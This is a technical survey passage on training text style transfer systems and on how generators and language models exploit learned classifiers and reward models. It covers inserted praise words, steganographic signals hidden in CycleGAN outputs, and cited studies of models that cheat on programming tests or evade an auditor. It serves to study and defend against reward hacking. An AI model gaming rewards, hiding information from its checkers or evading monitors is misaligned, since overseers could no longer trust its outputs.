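Iterative back-translation also stops the gradient at the output, but it treats the result as a training pair. Subramanian and colleagues trained their system on

$$L = -\lambda_{\text{AE}} \log p_\theta(x \mid x_c, s_x) - \lambda_{\text{BT}} \log p_\theta(x \mid \hat{y}, s_x).$$

Here $x_c$ is the source with some words missing and others out of order, and $\hat{y}$ is a rewrite sampled from the current model. Training then treats $\hat{y}$ as an ordinary input.

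Suppose the model turns the complaint into "the waiter was great and the soup was great". Training pairs this clumsy sentence with the real complaint as its target, which teaches the model to turn praise into complaints. To learn the opposite direction, the model turns real praise, such as "the staff was friendly and the food was hot", into some sort of complaint, then learns to produce the real sentence from it.

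This loss contains no style classifier, so there is no style reward to exploit. The model learns to use the style label because the corrupted source often lacks the words that carried the sentiment, and the label helps it fill them in. Early in training, when $\hat{y}$ has lost most of the content, the label is also the most useful information the model has.

The real targets also discourage odd phrasing, because training raises the probability of sentences that people wrote, and no reviewer wrote "great the waiter was rude and the soup was cold". If such a sentence appears as an input, the model learns to turn it into a normal one. A style reward can instead reinforce the odd sentence.

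Training on human-written targets does not guarantee that the model will keep the content of a new input. Subramanian and colleagues' system rewrote an annoyed social media post as a relaxed one by changing "Getting a speeding ticket" to "Getting a haircut followed by a cold foot massage". The result is fluent and recognisably follows the original post, but it describes a different event. The training inputs are also model outputs, whereas users supply human sentences, and Luo and colleagues point out that these synthetic pairs still differ from real ones.

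With the gradient stopped, the loss trains only the return pass, so it cannot directly correct an output that drops the waiter. Content has to be preserved indirectly. The same model handles both directions, and the corrupted sources teach it to carry words from input to output. Once some content survives in the synthetic inputs, the model can learn to carry it into the real targets. When Subramanian and colleagues removed back-translation, accuracy on short Yelp sentences fell from 80% to 69% and BLEU from 25.8 to 16.4. On full reviews, accuracy barely changed, but self-BLEU fell from 54.5 to 32.8.

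He, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, derived a similar loss from a model of missing data. They assumed that each complaint $x$ has a positive counterpart $\bar{y}$ that nobody wrote down. If $q(\bar{y} \mid x)$ is the generator's guess at the counterpart, then

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(\bar{y} \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid \bar{y})\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(\bar{y} \mid x)\,\|\,p(\bar{y})\right).$$

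Maximizing the expected reconstruction term is the same as minimizing the back-translation loss. The KL term keeps the distribution of generated sentences close to that of a language model of the target style. He et al. tried to pass the gradient of the reconstruction term through the generated words, using both Gumbel-softmax and REINFORCE, but neither did better than stopping the gradient. *SE-DAE* (2021) also uses iterative back-translation, on the grounds that reinforcement learning and adversarial networks make training too complex.

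Subramanian and colleagues could trade accuracy against content preservation by adjusting the sampling and the architecture. Three settings on Yelp gave accuracies of 87%, 85% and 74%, with BLEU scores of 14.6, 24.2 and 31.2. An unchanged copy of the input had an accuracy of 13% and a BLEU of 30.6. Crowdworkers preferred their system to the best of Li and colleagues' systems by 54.4% to 20.8%.

### Whether the style has to be removed first

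Both translating through French, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did, and training adversaries on hidden representations assume that a system should remove the old style before it adds the new one. Subramanian and colleagues tested whether adversarial training removes the old style and whether style transfer requires removing it.

Adversarial training removed little of the sentiment information from their encoders' vectors. A new classifier recovered sentiment with 93.8% accuracy from the vectors of an encoder trained without an adversary, and with 94.5% accuracy after training with an adversarial loss of strength 0.1. Even the strongest adversary lowered accuracy by less than 9 points.

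Removing the old style from the vectors was not necessary either. When Subramanian and colleagues added an adversary to their back-translation system, accuracy on full reviews went from 87% to 86% and self-BLEU from 54.5 to 45.5. On the short sentences, both accuracy and BLEU fell slightly. They concluded that the decoder can overwrite the old style when it receives a new label, even if the vectors still contain the old one. The results do not show that cleanly separating style from content would be harmful, and Subramanian and colleagues say explicitly that they do not regard it as undesirable. The adversary may have damaged the content without removing much style. *Text Style Transfer* lists several other systems that do without this separation.

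### DualRL

Luo and colleagues' DualRL system combines cycle consistency with a style reward. For sentiment transfer, one generator, $f$, turns negative sentences into positive ones, and another, $g$, does the reverse. A fixed, pretrained classifier scores the style of their outputs.

To train $f$, the system samples a rewrite $y'$ of the complaint $x$ and computes two rewards:

$$R_s = p_C(\text{positive} \mid y'), \qquad R_c = p_g(x \mid y').$$

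The style reward $R_s$ comes from the classifier. The content reward $R_c$ is the probability $g$ assigns to the original complaint given the rewrite. The total reward $R$ is the weighted harmonic mean of the two, and it trains $f$ through REINFORCE. No gradient passes through the classifier or $g$. The two generators then swap roles, with $g$ rewriting a positive sentence and $f$ supplying the content reward. Luo and colleagues also tried using the BLEU score between the source and the reconstructed sentence as the content reward, but it worked poorly.

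A generator that starts from random parameters would rarely write anything worth rewarding. Luo and colleagues therefore first trained both generators for five epochs on artificial pairs, which they made with a simple template system from Li and colleagues. During the main training they also used iterative back-translation. At intervals, $g$ turns a real positive sentence $y$ into a negative one, and $f$ learns to produce $y$ from it. The number of iterations $p$ between these updates grows with the iteration count $i$:

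$$p = \min\left(1.1^{\,i/1000},\ 100\right).$$

The updates happen at every iteration at first, but only at every hundredth iteration after about 48,000. The generators therefore learn from many human-written targets early on and mainly from the rewards later.

DualRL's closest competitor on Yelp was a 2018 system by Zhang and colleagues that treats style transfer as unsupervised machine translation. The classifier gave it a higher transfer accuracy than DualRL (95.4% against 85.6%), but its BLEU was lower (44.5 against 55.2). Three human annotators disagreed with the classifier and rated DualRL's style higher, at 4.11 out of 5 against 3.82. By Li and colleagues' standard of at least 4 out of 5 on every criterion, DualRL succeeded on 54% of Yelp sentences and the competitor on 40%. On formality, the figures were 28% and 21%.

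Luo and colleagues then trained the system on Yelp with only the rewards and with only the back-translated pairs:

| Training | Style | Content | Fluency | Successful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and pairs | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 54% |
| Rewards only | 4.29 | 4.08 | 3.73 | 43% |
| Pairs only | 3.45 | 4.19 | 4.31 | 41% |

The rewards improved style, while the back-translated pairs protected fluency. Luo and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong with rewards alone using a complaint about "really slow and lazy service" that becomes "really great and great service". The repeated "great" raises the classifier's score, and $g$ can copy the rest of the sentence. The back-translated pairs discourage this phrase because human reviewers seldom write it.

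However, human raters also gave the version trained only on rewards the highest rating for style, so its higher classifier accuracy reflected at least partly real style transfer. Training only on rewards mostly harmed fluency, which neither reward measures.

### Copying and removable words

If the model outputs its input unchanged whatever the label, reconstructing the original is trivial, and both the cycle loss and the self-reconstruction loss can reach 0. Dai and colleagues' system copied its input when they removed the style loss. Cycle consistency therefore cannot replace the style signal, and adding that signal brings back the classifier's weaknesses.

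Models trained with iterative back-translation can also learn to copy their input. When Subramanian and colleagues gave their decoder a separate vector for every input word, the model soon reached high self-BLEU and poor accuracy on full reviews. They merged the vectors in groups of five, which made word-by-word copying harder. In their ablation table, the version without merging still has an accuracy of 89% and a self-BLEU of 47.9, presumably because they selected a checkpoint from before the copying began.

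Inserting a word at the front of a sentence is almost as easy to reverse as copying the sentence. To recover the original from "great the waiter was rude and the soup was cold", the return pass only has to delete "great". With the invented probabilities used above, the cycle loss is 0 for this output and 1.39 for the genuine rewrite about the polite waiter and warm soup. The insertion has the lower loss because it keeps the whole complaint.

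DualRL's rewards would also be higher for the insertion than for the honest rewrite. With the earlier invented classifier, the insertion had a style score of 0.88 and the honest rewrite 0.73. If $g$ recovers the complaint with probability 1 from the insertion and 0.25 from the honest rewrite, the total rewards are 0.97 and 0.29. Rewarding the return trip can thus give this exploit a larger advantage than a style reward alone would. DualRL's protection against it has to come from its human-written targets.

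In Dai and colleagues' published examples, the model mostly replaces sentiment words instead of inserting them, but their evaluation does not measure how often insertions occur. Some outputs are ungrammatical in other ways. In one, a complaint about rude staff becomes a statement that they "always have provides customer service".

The cycle loss can reach 0 even when the output is about a different subject from the source. Suppose the shuffle applied to the perfect rewriter's outputs always sends the same complaint to the same praise. Each output then identifies its source exactly, so $I(X;Y)$ is as high as it can be, and a sufficiently powerful return model can learn to undo the shuffle. Real generators are unlikely to learn such an arbitrary table, since keeping the words is much easier, but this preference comes from the architecture and the reconstruction training, not from the cycle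 loss.

### Information hidden in the output

CycleGAN, the image system that popularized cycle consistency, learned to preserve information invisibly. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it to convert aerial photographs into maps and back, using about 1,000 images of each kind. In one example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey area on the map, but the model that converted maps back into photographs restored the dots exactly.

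The map contained a signal too faint for the eye to see. Increasing the contrast revealed variation in areas that had looked uniform. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and compressing the map with ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) compares the signal to a full-resolution blueprint hidden inside the map.

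Chu and colleagues attribute the hiding to the difference in detail between the two collections. Many photographs correspond to the same map, so a map with nothing hidden in it cannot contain enough information to restore one particular photograph. They also showed that they could make the return model produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint pattern to almost any map. The pattern needed became weaker as training went on.

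A generator can only exploit errors that a fixed classifier already has, whereas the return model learns during training to decode the hidden signal better. *StegoGAN* (2024) gives the unmatched details a separate route through the network and adds noise to the generated image, which usually destroys hidden information.

Formality has a similar imbalance, because one formal sentence can correspond to many informal ones with different spelling, capitals and punctuation. Luo and colleagues' system changed "(That's what i called it) but, why?" to "It is what i called it, but why?" Nothing in this output indicates to the return model that the original had brackets. The cycle loss therefore penalizes the generator for deleting informal features that the task requires it to delete. The output keeps the lowercase "i", but one example cannot show that the cycle loss was responsible.

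No study of text style transfer seems to have reported hidden information like that in the maps. Words leave less room to hide it because changing one is visible, but word probabilities can change without changing the printed word. For example, a generator might give "great" a probability of 0.90, "good" 0.07 and "nice" 0.03. If the last two values were swapped, the printed word would still be "great", but a return model that takes the probabilities as input would receive different numbers.

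Wang and Lee (2018), in *Learning to Encode Text as Human-Readable Summaries using Generative Adversarial Networks*, observed this in a summarizer. Their generator wrote a short text from which a second model had to reconstruct the full document. When the second model received the generator's word probabilities directly, the generator learned to store information about the document in them, and the probabilities no longer yielded meaningful sentences. Wang and Lee switched to sampled words and trained the generator with REINFORCE. Dai and colleagues' return pass also receives word probabilities, so their model could store information in the same way. Running the return pass on the output words instead would show how much it relies on that information, but they do not report such a test.

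Using actual words closes that channel but does not keep the language normal. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, connected a French–English translator to an English–German one. They rewarded the first with the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, and trained the second on the English it received. The BLEU score of the German translations rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while that of the intermediate English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. The intermediate text had drifted from ordinary English towards messages that worked better for translation into German. The French–English translator also tended to repeat the same token, so the researchers had to limit the length of its output.

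Most of the improvement in German was possible without this drift. When Lee, Cho and Kiela kept the English translator fixed and trained only the German one, BLEU still rose to 22.4. A reward for probable English reduced the drift without eliminating it, and adding a reward for matching a picture of the scene reduced it further.

That experiment involved translation into German rather than back into the source language, but DualRL also trains a model whose reward depends on a partner that is still learning. DualRL loses fluency when trained with rewards alone. This is consistent with such drift, but the classifier giving high scores to repeated praise could explain it equally well.

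## Retraining or replacing the classifier

A generator can exploit an error in a fixed style classifier for as long as training lasts. Training on human-written targets, as in DualRL, limits this exploitation but doesn't correct the error. The direct fix is to keep training the classifier on the sentences it misclassified, labelled as failures. Some researchers have instead replaced the classifier with a model that scores sentences differently.

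### Outputs as counterexamples

*Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* reports that when the classifier was trained only beforehand, the generator learned to maximize the classifier's score without producing sentences in the target style. The classifier therefore continued to learn during the run, from human sentences in the target style labelled 1 and generator outputs labelled 0.

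The effect of this loss is easiest to see from its optimum. If $p_s(y)$ is the probability of a sentence among the human examples and $q(y)$ its probability among the outputs, the best possible classifier gives the score

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_s(y)}{p_s(y) + q(y)}.$$

A sentence that the generator writes a hundred times as often as people do scores about 0.01, however positive its words are. An exploit therefore earns less reward as the generator uses it more often. But good rewrites are also labeled 0. If the outputs matched the human sentences perfectly, every sentence would score 0.5 and the reward would no longer guide the generator.

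People judged the finished system's output closer to the target style than the source text in 90% of negative-to-positive transfers and 83% of informal-to-formal ones. However, the main results include no version with a fixed classifier, so they do not show how much the updates contributed.

Liu and colleagues do provide such a comparison, for the Amazon reviews on which their generator had learned to swap nouns for "game". Their classifier $f$ takes a sentence and a style label, and estimates whether the two belong together. When they updated it, they trained it to accept human sentences with their own label and to reject two things: human sentences with the opposite label, and outputs with the label that the generator was aiming for. With $\bar{s}$ for the opposite style, the optimum is

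$$f^*(y, s) = \frac{p_s(y)}{p_s(y) + p_{\bar{s}}(y) + q(y)}.$$

A rough calculation shows how adding the generator's outputs as counterexamples changes the classifier's score for "game". Suppose the classifier's only feature is whether a sentence contains that word. The training data have about 2.7 uses per 100 negative sentences and 0.02 per 100 positive ones, so a classifier trained only on human sentences would give a sentence with "game" a score of 0.99 for negative sentiment. The exploiting generator used the word 291 times in 500 outputs, or about 58 times per 100. Adding these outputs as counterexamples lowers the score to $2.7 / (2.7 + 0.02 + 58) = 0.04$, which makes the word evidence against the target style.

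Updating the classifier removes the incentive to insert "game" before the generator stops using the word. Under the updated classifier, a sentence without "game" scores about 0.33, and a sentence with it scores the same when the generator uses the word about 27 times in 500 outputs, roughly twice the human rate. Liu and colleagues counted 26 uses after the update. None of the 500 source reviews contained the word, so the generator was still swapping it in, though much less often.

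The match is this close partly by luck. The same calculation predicts that "phone" would appear 27 times in outputs meant to be positive. If the published table sorts both words the same way, it appeared 45 times, compared with 6 in the source sentences.

Updating the classifier also lowered the measured accuracy, as a repair of this kind should. A BERT-based classifier assigned the target sentiment to 70.4% of the noun-swapping version's outputs, 57.6% of the repaired version's and 51.3% of the human rewrites. Human raters scored the repaired system higher for style than Tag&Gen, an earlier system (2.09 versus 1.98 out of 3), although Tag&Gen's accuracy was almost 18 points higher by the usual measure.

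### Catching a stray first word

On Yelp, Liu and colleagues largely stopped their generator from starting outputs with a word such as "great" by adding a perplexity reward and a real/fake discriminator. Deleting the first word then lowered accuracy by 6 points instead of 37.

They state that the perplexity reward alone was not sufficient, because perplexity is not sensitive enough to such a local change. The reason is that it averages over the whole sentence. Suppose a sentence has $T$ words and perplexity $P$. A new first word adds its own negative log-probability, $a$, and makes the words after it less probable, which adds a further $b$. The new perplexity $P'$ satisfies

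$$\log P' = \frac{T \log P + a + b}{T + 1}.$$

Suppose a ten-word complaint has a perplexity of 200, so that each word contributes $\log 200 = 5.3$ on average. Many reviews begin with "great", so suppose that adding this word to the front contributes $a = 4$, and that the awkward join with the next word adds 3. Perplexity then rises from 200 to about 233, which is small compared with the normal variation between sentences. If the word and the join together added 5.3, perplexity would not change.

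A discriminator can learn the pattern itself rather than average in this way. The pattern, an opinion word followed by a complete sentence, is common in the outputs and rare in reviews. Liu and colleagues give no scores for the perplexity reward without the discriminator, so their results do not separate the two contributions.

### A language model in place of the classifier

In 2018, Yang and colleagues proposed using language models instead of a classifier as the discriminator. They trained one language model on each style's sentences and used the target style's model to score the generator's outputs. Sentences that are ungrammatical or in the wrong style should have low probability under that model.

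The language model also shows which word is at fault, because it predicts every word from the ones before it. If $\tilde{p}_t(v)$ is the generator's probability for word $v$ at position $t$ and $\hat{p}_t(v)$ is the language model's, the generator's loss is

$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v} \tilde{p}_t(v)\, \log \hat{p}_t(v).$$

For "great the waiter was rude", the loss would be high at "the" because "the" seldom follows "great". A binary classifier, by contrast, returns a single number for the whole sentence.

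Yang and colleagues first considered training the language model as an adversary. It would learn to raise the probability of human sentences and lower that of the generator's outputs, with a weight $\gamma$ on the second part:

$$L(\text{LM}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}\left[-\log p_{\text{LM}}(y)\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim \text{generator}}\left[\log p_{\text{LM}}(\tilde{y})\right].$$

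They suspected that the second part was unnecessary because a language model's probabilities, unlike a style classifier's scores, must add up to 1 over all possible sentences. Raising the probabilities of human sentences therefore lowers the total for all other sentences.

They tested this on a decipherment task, replacing a share of the vocabulary in Yelp sentences with code words and asking the system to recover the original text. Including the generator's outputs as negative examples raised BLEU from 62.9 to 63.8 when 80% of the words were replaced, but lowered it from 49.3 to 44.2 when all of them were. Training also became very unstable and often diverged. They therefore set $\gamma$ to 0, which leaves an ordinary language model that is not trained on the generator's outputs.

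On Yelp sentiment, they compared this model with the two earlier kinds of training signal and with a combination:

| Training signal | Transfer accuracy | Self-BLEU | Perplexity of negative outputs | Perplexity of positive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real/fake discriminators (Shen and colleagues) | 79.5 | 12.4 | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Style classifier (Hu and colleagues) | 87.7 | 65.6 | 115.6 | 239.8 |
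| Language model | 83.3 | 38.6 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Language model and style classifier | 91.2 | 57.8 | 47.0 | 60.9 |

The language model alone beat the real/fake discriminators on every measure, but it was a weaker style signal than the classifier. Adding the classifier back raised accuracy by 8 points and BLEU against human rewrites from 13.4 to 22.3, though perplexity got somewhat worse. The best system therefore still depended on a style classifier, and used the language model to limit the classifier's unwanted effects. The perplexity figures favour the new method somewhat, because they come from language models trained on the target style, the same kind of model that supplied the training signal.

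A language model has its own biases, the first of which is towards short outputs. At a perplexity of 40, every word adds about $\log 40 = 3.7$ to the loss, so a ten-word sentence has a loss of about 37 and a three-word sentence only 11. In early experiments, Yang and colleagues saw the outputs collapse into very short sentences. They stabilized training by dividing the loss by the length and forcing each output to have the same length as its source. The fixed length has a side effect that they do not discuss. The generator can no longer insert "great" at the front without removing another word, but it also can't produce a good rewrite that is longer than the source.

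The second bias is towards frequent words. In one example, the language-model version turned "my goodness it was so gross" into "my food it was so good." The sentiment is right, but "goodness" has become "food", a much more common word in restaurant reviews. Yang and colleagues call this over-smoothing. The loss encourages it because, for a fixed language model, $L_{\text{LM}}$ is lowest when the generator puts all its probability on the language model's most likely word. This differs from their statement that the loss is lowest when the two distributions agree, which would be true if the language model were adapting to the generator rather than the reverse. The KL term of He and colleagues avoids over-smoothing, since it also rewards the generator for spreading its probability over several words.

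Over-smoothing may also explain why the negative outputs in the table had a lower perplexity (30.3) than human negative reviews (35.8). Text that is more predictable than what people write has probably lost some specific details.

### Why a ratio rewards strange sentences

Yang and colleagues' result raises the question of why a classifier harms fluency in the first place. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Style Transformer with Energy-based Interpretation*, give an explanation based on energy, a number that is low for sentences typical of a style and high for untypical ones. They read the discriminator of Dai and colleagues' system, Style Transformer, as a comparison of two energies:

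$$D(s \mid y) = \frac{e^{-E(y,s)}}{e^{-E(y,s)} + e^{-E(y,\bar{s})}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(E(y,\bar{s}) - E(y,s)\right)}}.$$

Only the difference between the energies affects the score, so the generator can raise the score by making the sentence either more typical of the target style or less typical of the source style. The two styles come from the same corpus and share most of their grammar, vocabulary and topics. A sentence that becomes less typical of negative restaurant reviews can therefore easily become less typical of restaurant reviews in general.

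Some invented energies show the problem:

| Invented output | Energy as a positive review | Energy as a negative review | Probability of positive | Style loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A normal positive review | 20 | 24 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| A scrambled sentence | 60 | 70 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

The scrambled sentence is far less typical of either style, but the classifier scores it higher because the gap between its energies is wider. The ratio does not reflect that both energies are high, which is the sign that an output is unlike the training data.

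Cho and colleagues restore that information with a fluency loss, the output's cross-entropy under a language model of the target style. This loss serves as $E(y,s)$ on its own. They give it a weight of 0.05 and the style loss a weight of 1. If the fluency loss equals the energy in the table, the total loss is 1.02 for the normal review and 3.00 for the scrambled sentence, which reverses their order.

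Style Transformer's discriminator learns from the generator's outputs throughout training, yet the model still produces garbled sentences, so updating the classifier is not enough to keep the language intact. When Cho and colleagues ran it on unprocessed Amazon reviews, it reached an accuracy of 67.5% with a perplexity of 528. Given "This item does not provide full coverage as the picture suggests", it wrote "This item does am scratch full retains as the manual magnets." On formality data, its perplexity jumped early in training and then fell part of the way back. This fits the energy explanation, in which the generator first moves away from the source style and later approaches the target style, though one would also expect a jump from any generator that has just begun to change its inputs.

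Their own system, which wrote "This item provides full coverage as the picture suggests" for the same sentence, changes several things at once. The discriminator and language model receive the generator's word probabilities, so all three must share a vocabulary. Popular pretrained models do not, and Cho and colleagues therefore built all three from BART, a model pretrained to repair corrupted text. They then removed parts of the system in tests on formality:

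| Version | Transfer accuracy | Similarity to human rewrites | Outputs judged grammatical by a classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.4 | 76.4 | 79.8 | 34 |
| No fluency loss | 90.8 | 82.4 | 75.4 | 41 |
| No pretraining for the discriminator | 90.8 | 74.7 | 65.1 | 44 |
| Neither | 92.0 | 74.6 | 51.7 | 54 |
| Style Transformer | 63.4 | 74.5 | 45.6 | 167 |

The fluency loss helped but lowered similarity by 6 points. A pretrained discriminator improved grammar more than the fluency loss did. Most of the fall in perplexity from 167 to 34 occurred without either, so it presumably came from the pretrained generator. The energy argument explains why a classifier rewards strange sentences, but the remedy derived from it accounts for only a modest part of the improvement.

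Cho and colleagues acknowledge that training remained unstable. Training longer did not reliably improve the results, and they had to choose carefully among saved versions of the model.

### A reward that keeps moving

Updating the discriminator generally makes training less stable. Suppose the discriminator learns to reject sentences that start with "great", and the generator switches to "amazing". If the discriminator then trains only on recent outputs, it may stop rejecting "great", and the generator can go back to using it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which adds a discriminator to language model training, lists this kind of cycling and forgetting among the common failures of adversarial training. Its remedy is to train the discriminator on a mixture of recent and older outputs.

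The discriminator can also fall behind the generator. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a single discriminator update per generator update leaves the reward noisy and open to exploitation. Its method instead makes several discriminator updates, stores earlier outputs, and caps the reward for any one token. Cho and colleagues likewise updated their discriminator twice for each generator step.

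Researchers still use real/fake discriminators to defend against exploitation. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a model that plays chords along with a person. The model could raise its task reward through unrealistic shortcuts, so its developers added the reward $-\log(1 - D(y))$, where $D(y)$ estimates whether a chord sequence came from real music. They too found that the changing reward destabilized training, and they adopted a two-phase schedule for updating the discriminator.

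### Searching for errors on purpose

All these methods wait for the generator to find an error. Researchers who train general-purpose assistants have tried to find the errors first. Their systems learn from a preference reward model, which scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and learns from pairs in which people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$:

$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right)}}\right].$$

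Like a style classifier, it is a learned score that a generator can exploit. None of the studies below tested its method on text style transfer.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, introduced a method called REFORM, in which the reward model guides the search for its own mistakes. To find bad responses with high scores, they first train a language model on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each position $i$, they take that model's most probable next tokens and choose the one that maximizes

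$$r\big(x, [y_{<i}, y_i]\big) + \alpha \log \pi^-(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $\pi^-$ is the badly behaved model and $\alpha$ sets how much weight its probabilities receive. The first term leads towards a high reward, while the second keeps the text readable and bad. A similar search with a well-behaved model looks for good responses with low scores.

They ran the search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, kept the variants that the reward model ranked wrongly, and retrained it on the original data plus the corrected pairs. On one dataset, this added about 4,250 pairs to the original 42,500. The retrained model was generally more robust to padding, repetition and misspellings, but slightly less robust in some tests with capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, a difference of about 3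 and 9 pairs respectively out of 512.

REFORM found good responses with low scores more effectively than the alternatives did. For bad responses with high scores, which are the ones a generator exploits, it was only about as effective as random changes or prompting a language model. Pathmanathan and Huang also state that the search may never produce all possible failures.

In style transfer, the method would need sentences whose sentiment is known. It could start from complaints, search for variants that the classifier accepts as praise, and add these to the training data labeled as complaints. But unconstrained rewrites often change the sentiment for human readers too, as the attacks on sentiment classifiers showed. Some of the new labels would be wrong, and the classifier would learn to reject real praise.

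*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) presents Adv-RM, which searches for responses on which several reward models disagree. It takes about three times as much compute as standard training, and it can miss a bad response that every model scores highly. Disagreement reveals a classifier's own errors, $u_C(y)$, but not the errors that classifiers share, $b(y)$, such as the one involving the word "game" in the Amazon reviews.

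There is some evidence that adversarial retraining helps the models that later learn from the reward. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), language models that learned from adversarially trained reward models drifted less from their starting point, and another language model preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not increase this preference by a statistically significant amount.

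Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a second model to guard it. In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to obtain high rewards. An Auditor learns to tell its exploits from genuine responses, using the reward model's internal activations $h$ instead of its final score. The Hacker also earns a reward for escaping detection, so both keep improving. In the second stage, the Auditor's estimate $A(h)$ that a response is genuine scales down the reward for a new model:

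$$R_{\text{gated}}(x, y) = r(x,y) \cdot A(h)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how severely suspicion reduces the reward.

Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's outputs, which makes for a direct comparison between correcting a score and guarding it. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, were as follows:

| Measure of exploitation (lower is better) | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
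|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user's wrong objection | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining removed much of the exploitation, and the Auditor removed more. Beigi and colleagues call the retrained reward model "a one-time fix" that the language model can eventually get around, and say the Auditor protects continuously. But the Auditor doesn't change during the second stage either, so its advantage must come from something else, perhaps its long contest with an opponent trained to evade it, or its access to the internal activations.

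The Auditor's performance also depends on whether it was trained on similar exploits. An Auditor trained on programming tests separated genuine from cheating solutions with an AUC of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Auditors trained on the other two problems scored only 0.58 and 0.55 on the same task.

### New exploits after a repair

Updating the classifier corrects its error $\varepsilon(y)$ on sentences that the generator or a search has already produced. The update may also correct the error on similar sentences, but the loss does not constrain the scores of dissimilar ones. Once the known exploits no longer earn high rewards, training favors other sentences that do.

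In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the quality of the replies, according to a separate benchmark, rose at first and then declined. They collected the habits that the language model had been exploiting and built about 15,000 new pairs of replies in which the preferred reply had none of these habits and the other had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 pairs and retrained the reward model.

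The new reward model was as accurate as the old one on test pairs (78.6% against 78.5%). When the language model was trained on it, quality again rose and then declined while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits were different from those in the first run. This is one repair in one domain, but a demanding test, because the new pairs included many examples of the known exploits.

Dynalize adds penalties during training instead of correcting the reward model. Every five steps, a large language model examines 32 recent responses and may describe one new pattern that seems to raise the reward model's score. A smaller model then checks every response for the listed patterns, and each one it finds lowers that response's reward by 0.5. Late in training, the benchmark score for counselling was 3.84 with Dynalize and 3.39 without it.

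Baldo and colleagues also tested Dynalize on short stories. Training with the reward model alone produced an equivalent of the "game" exploit, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize still has to detect a habit before it can penalize it. In the counselling experiment, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew just as it did without penalties, until a penalty that explicitly covered the habit was added.

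## Keeping the generator close to a pretrained language model

Repairing a style classifier corrects only the errors already found. Another defence is to leave the classifier unchanged and penalize the generator for sentences that a normal language model would be unlikely to write. For example, "Great the waiter was rude and the soup was cold" gets a high style reward, but a model pretrained on ordinary text gives it a very low probability.

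In most recent systems, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on a small set of pairs, written by people or by another language model, until it can do the task passably. They then apply reinforcement learning with a style reward, usually a content reward, and often a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

The two common algorithms are PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces outputs that score higher than predicted. It also clips each update, so that changing an output's probability beyond a set proportion in one step doesn't improve the objective. GRPO, as *Translation with Thought* (2026) explains, replaces the second network's prediction with the average reward of a group of outputs. It keeps the clipping and usually subtracts the KL penalty in the same objective.

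Clipping limits how much the generator changes from one version to the next, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty measures the generator's total distance from a fixed reference model.

### What an exploit costs

For a source $x$, the generator $p$ maximizes

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

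where $r$ is the total reward, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The second expectation is the KL divergence. Collecting the terms gives

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*), \qquad p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible generator is $p^*$. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$.

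Suppose the reference model is $e^6$ (about 403) times less likely to write a certain exploit than an honest rewrite, but the exploit earns 0.2 more reward. At the optimum,

$$\frac{p^*(\text{exploit})}{p^*(\text{honest})} = e^{-6 + 0.2/\beta},$$

so the exploit becomes the more likely of the two once $\beta$ falls below $0.2/6 = 0.033$.

| $\beta$ | Cost of the exploit's rarity ($6\beta$) | Exploits for every honest rewrite |
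|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.018 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.033 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 55 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.2 million |

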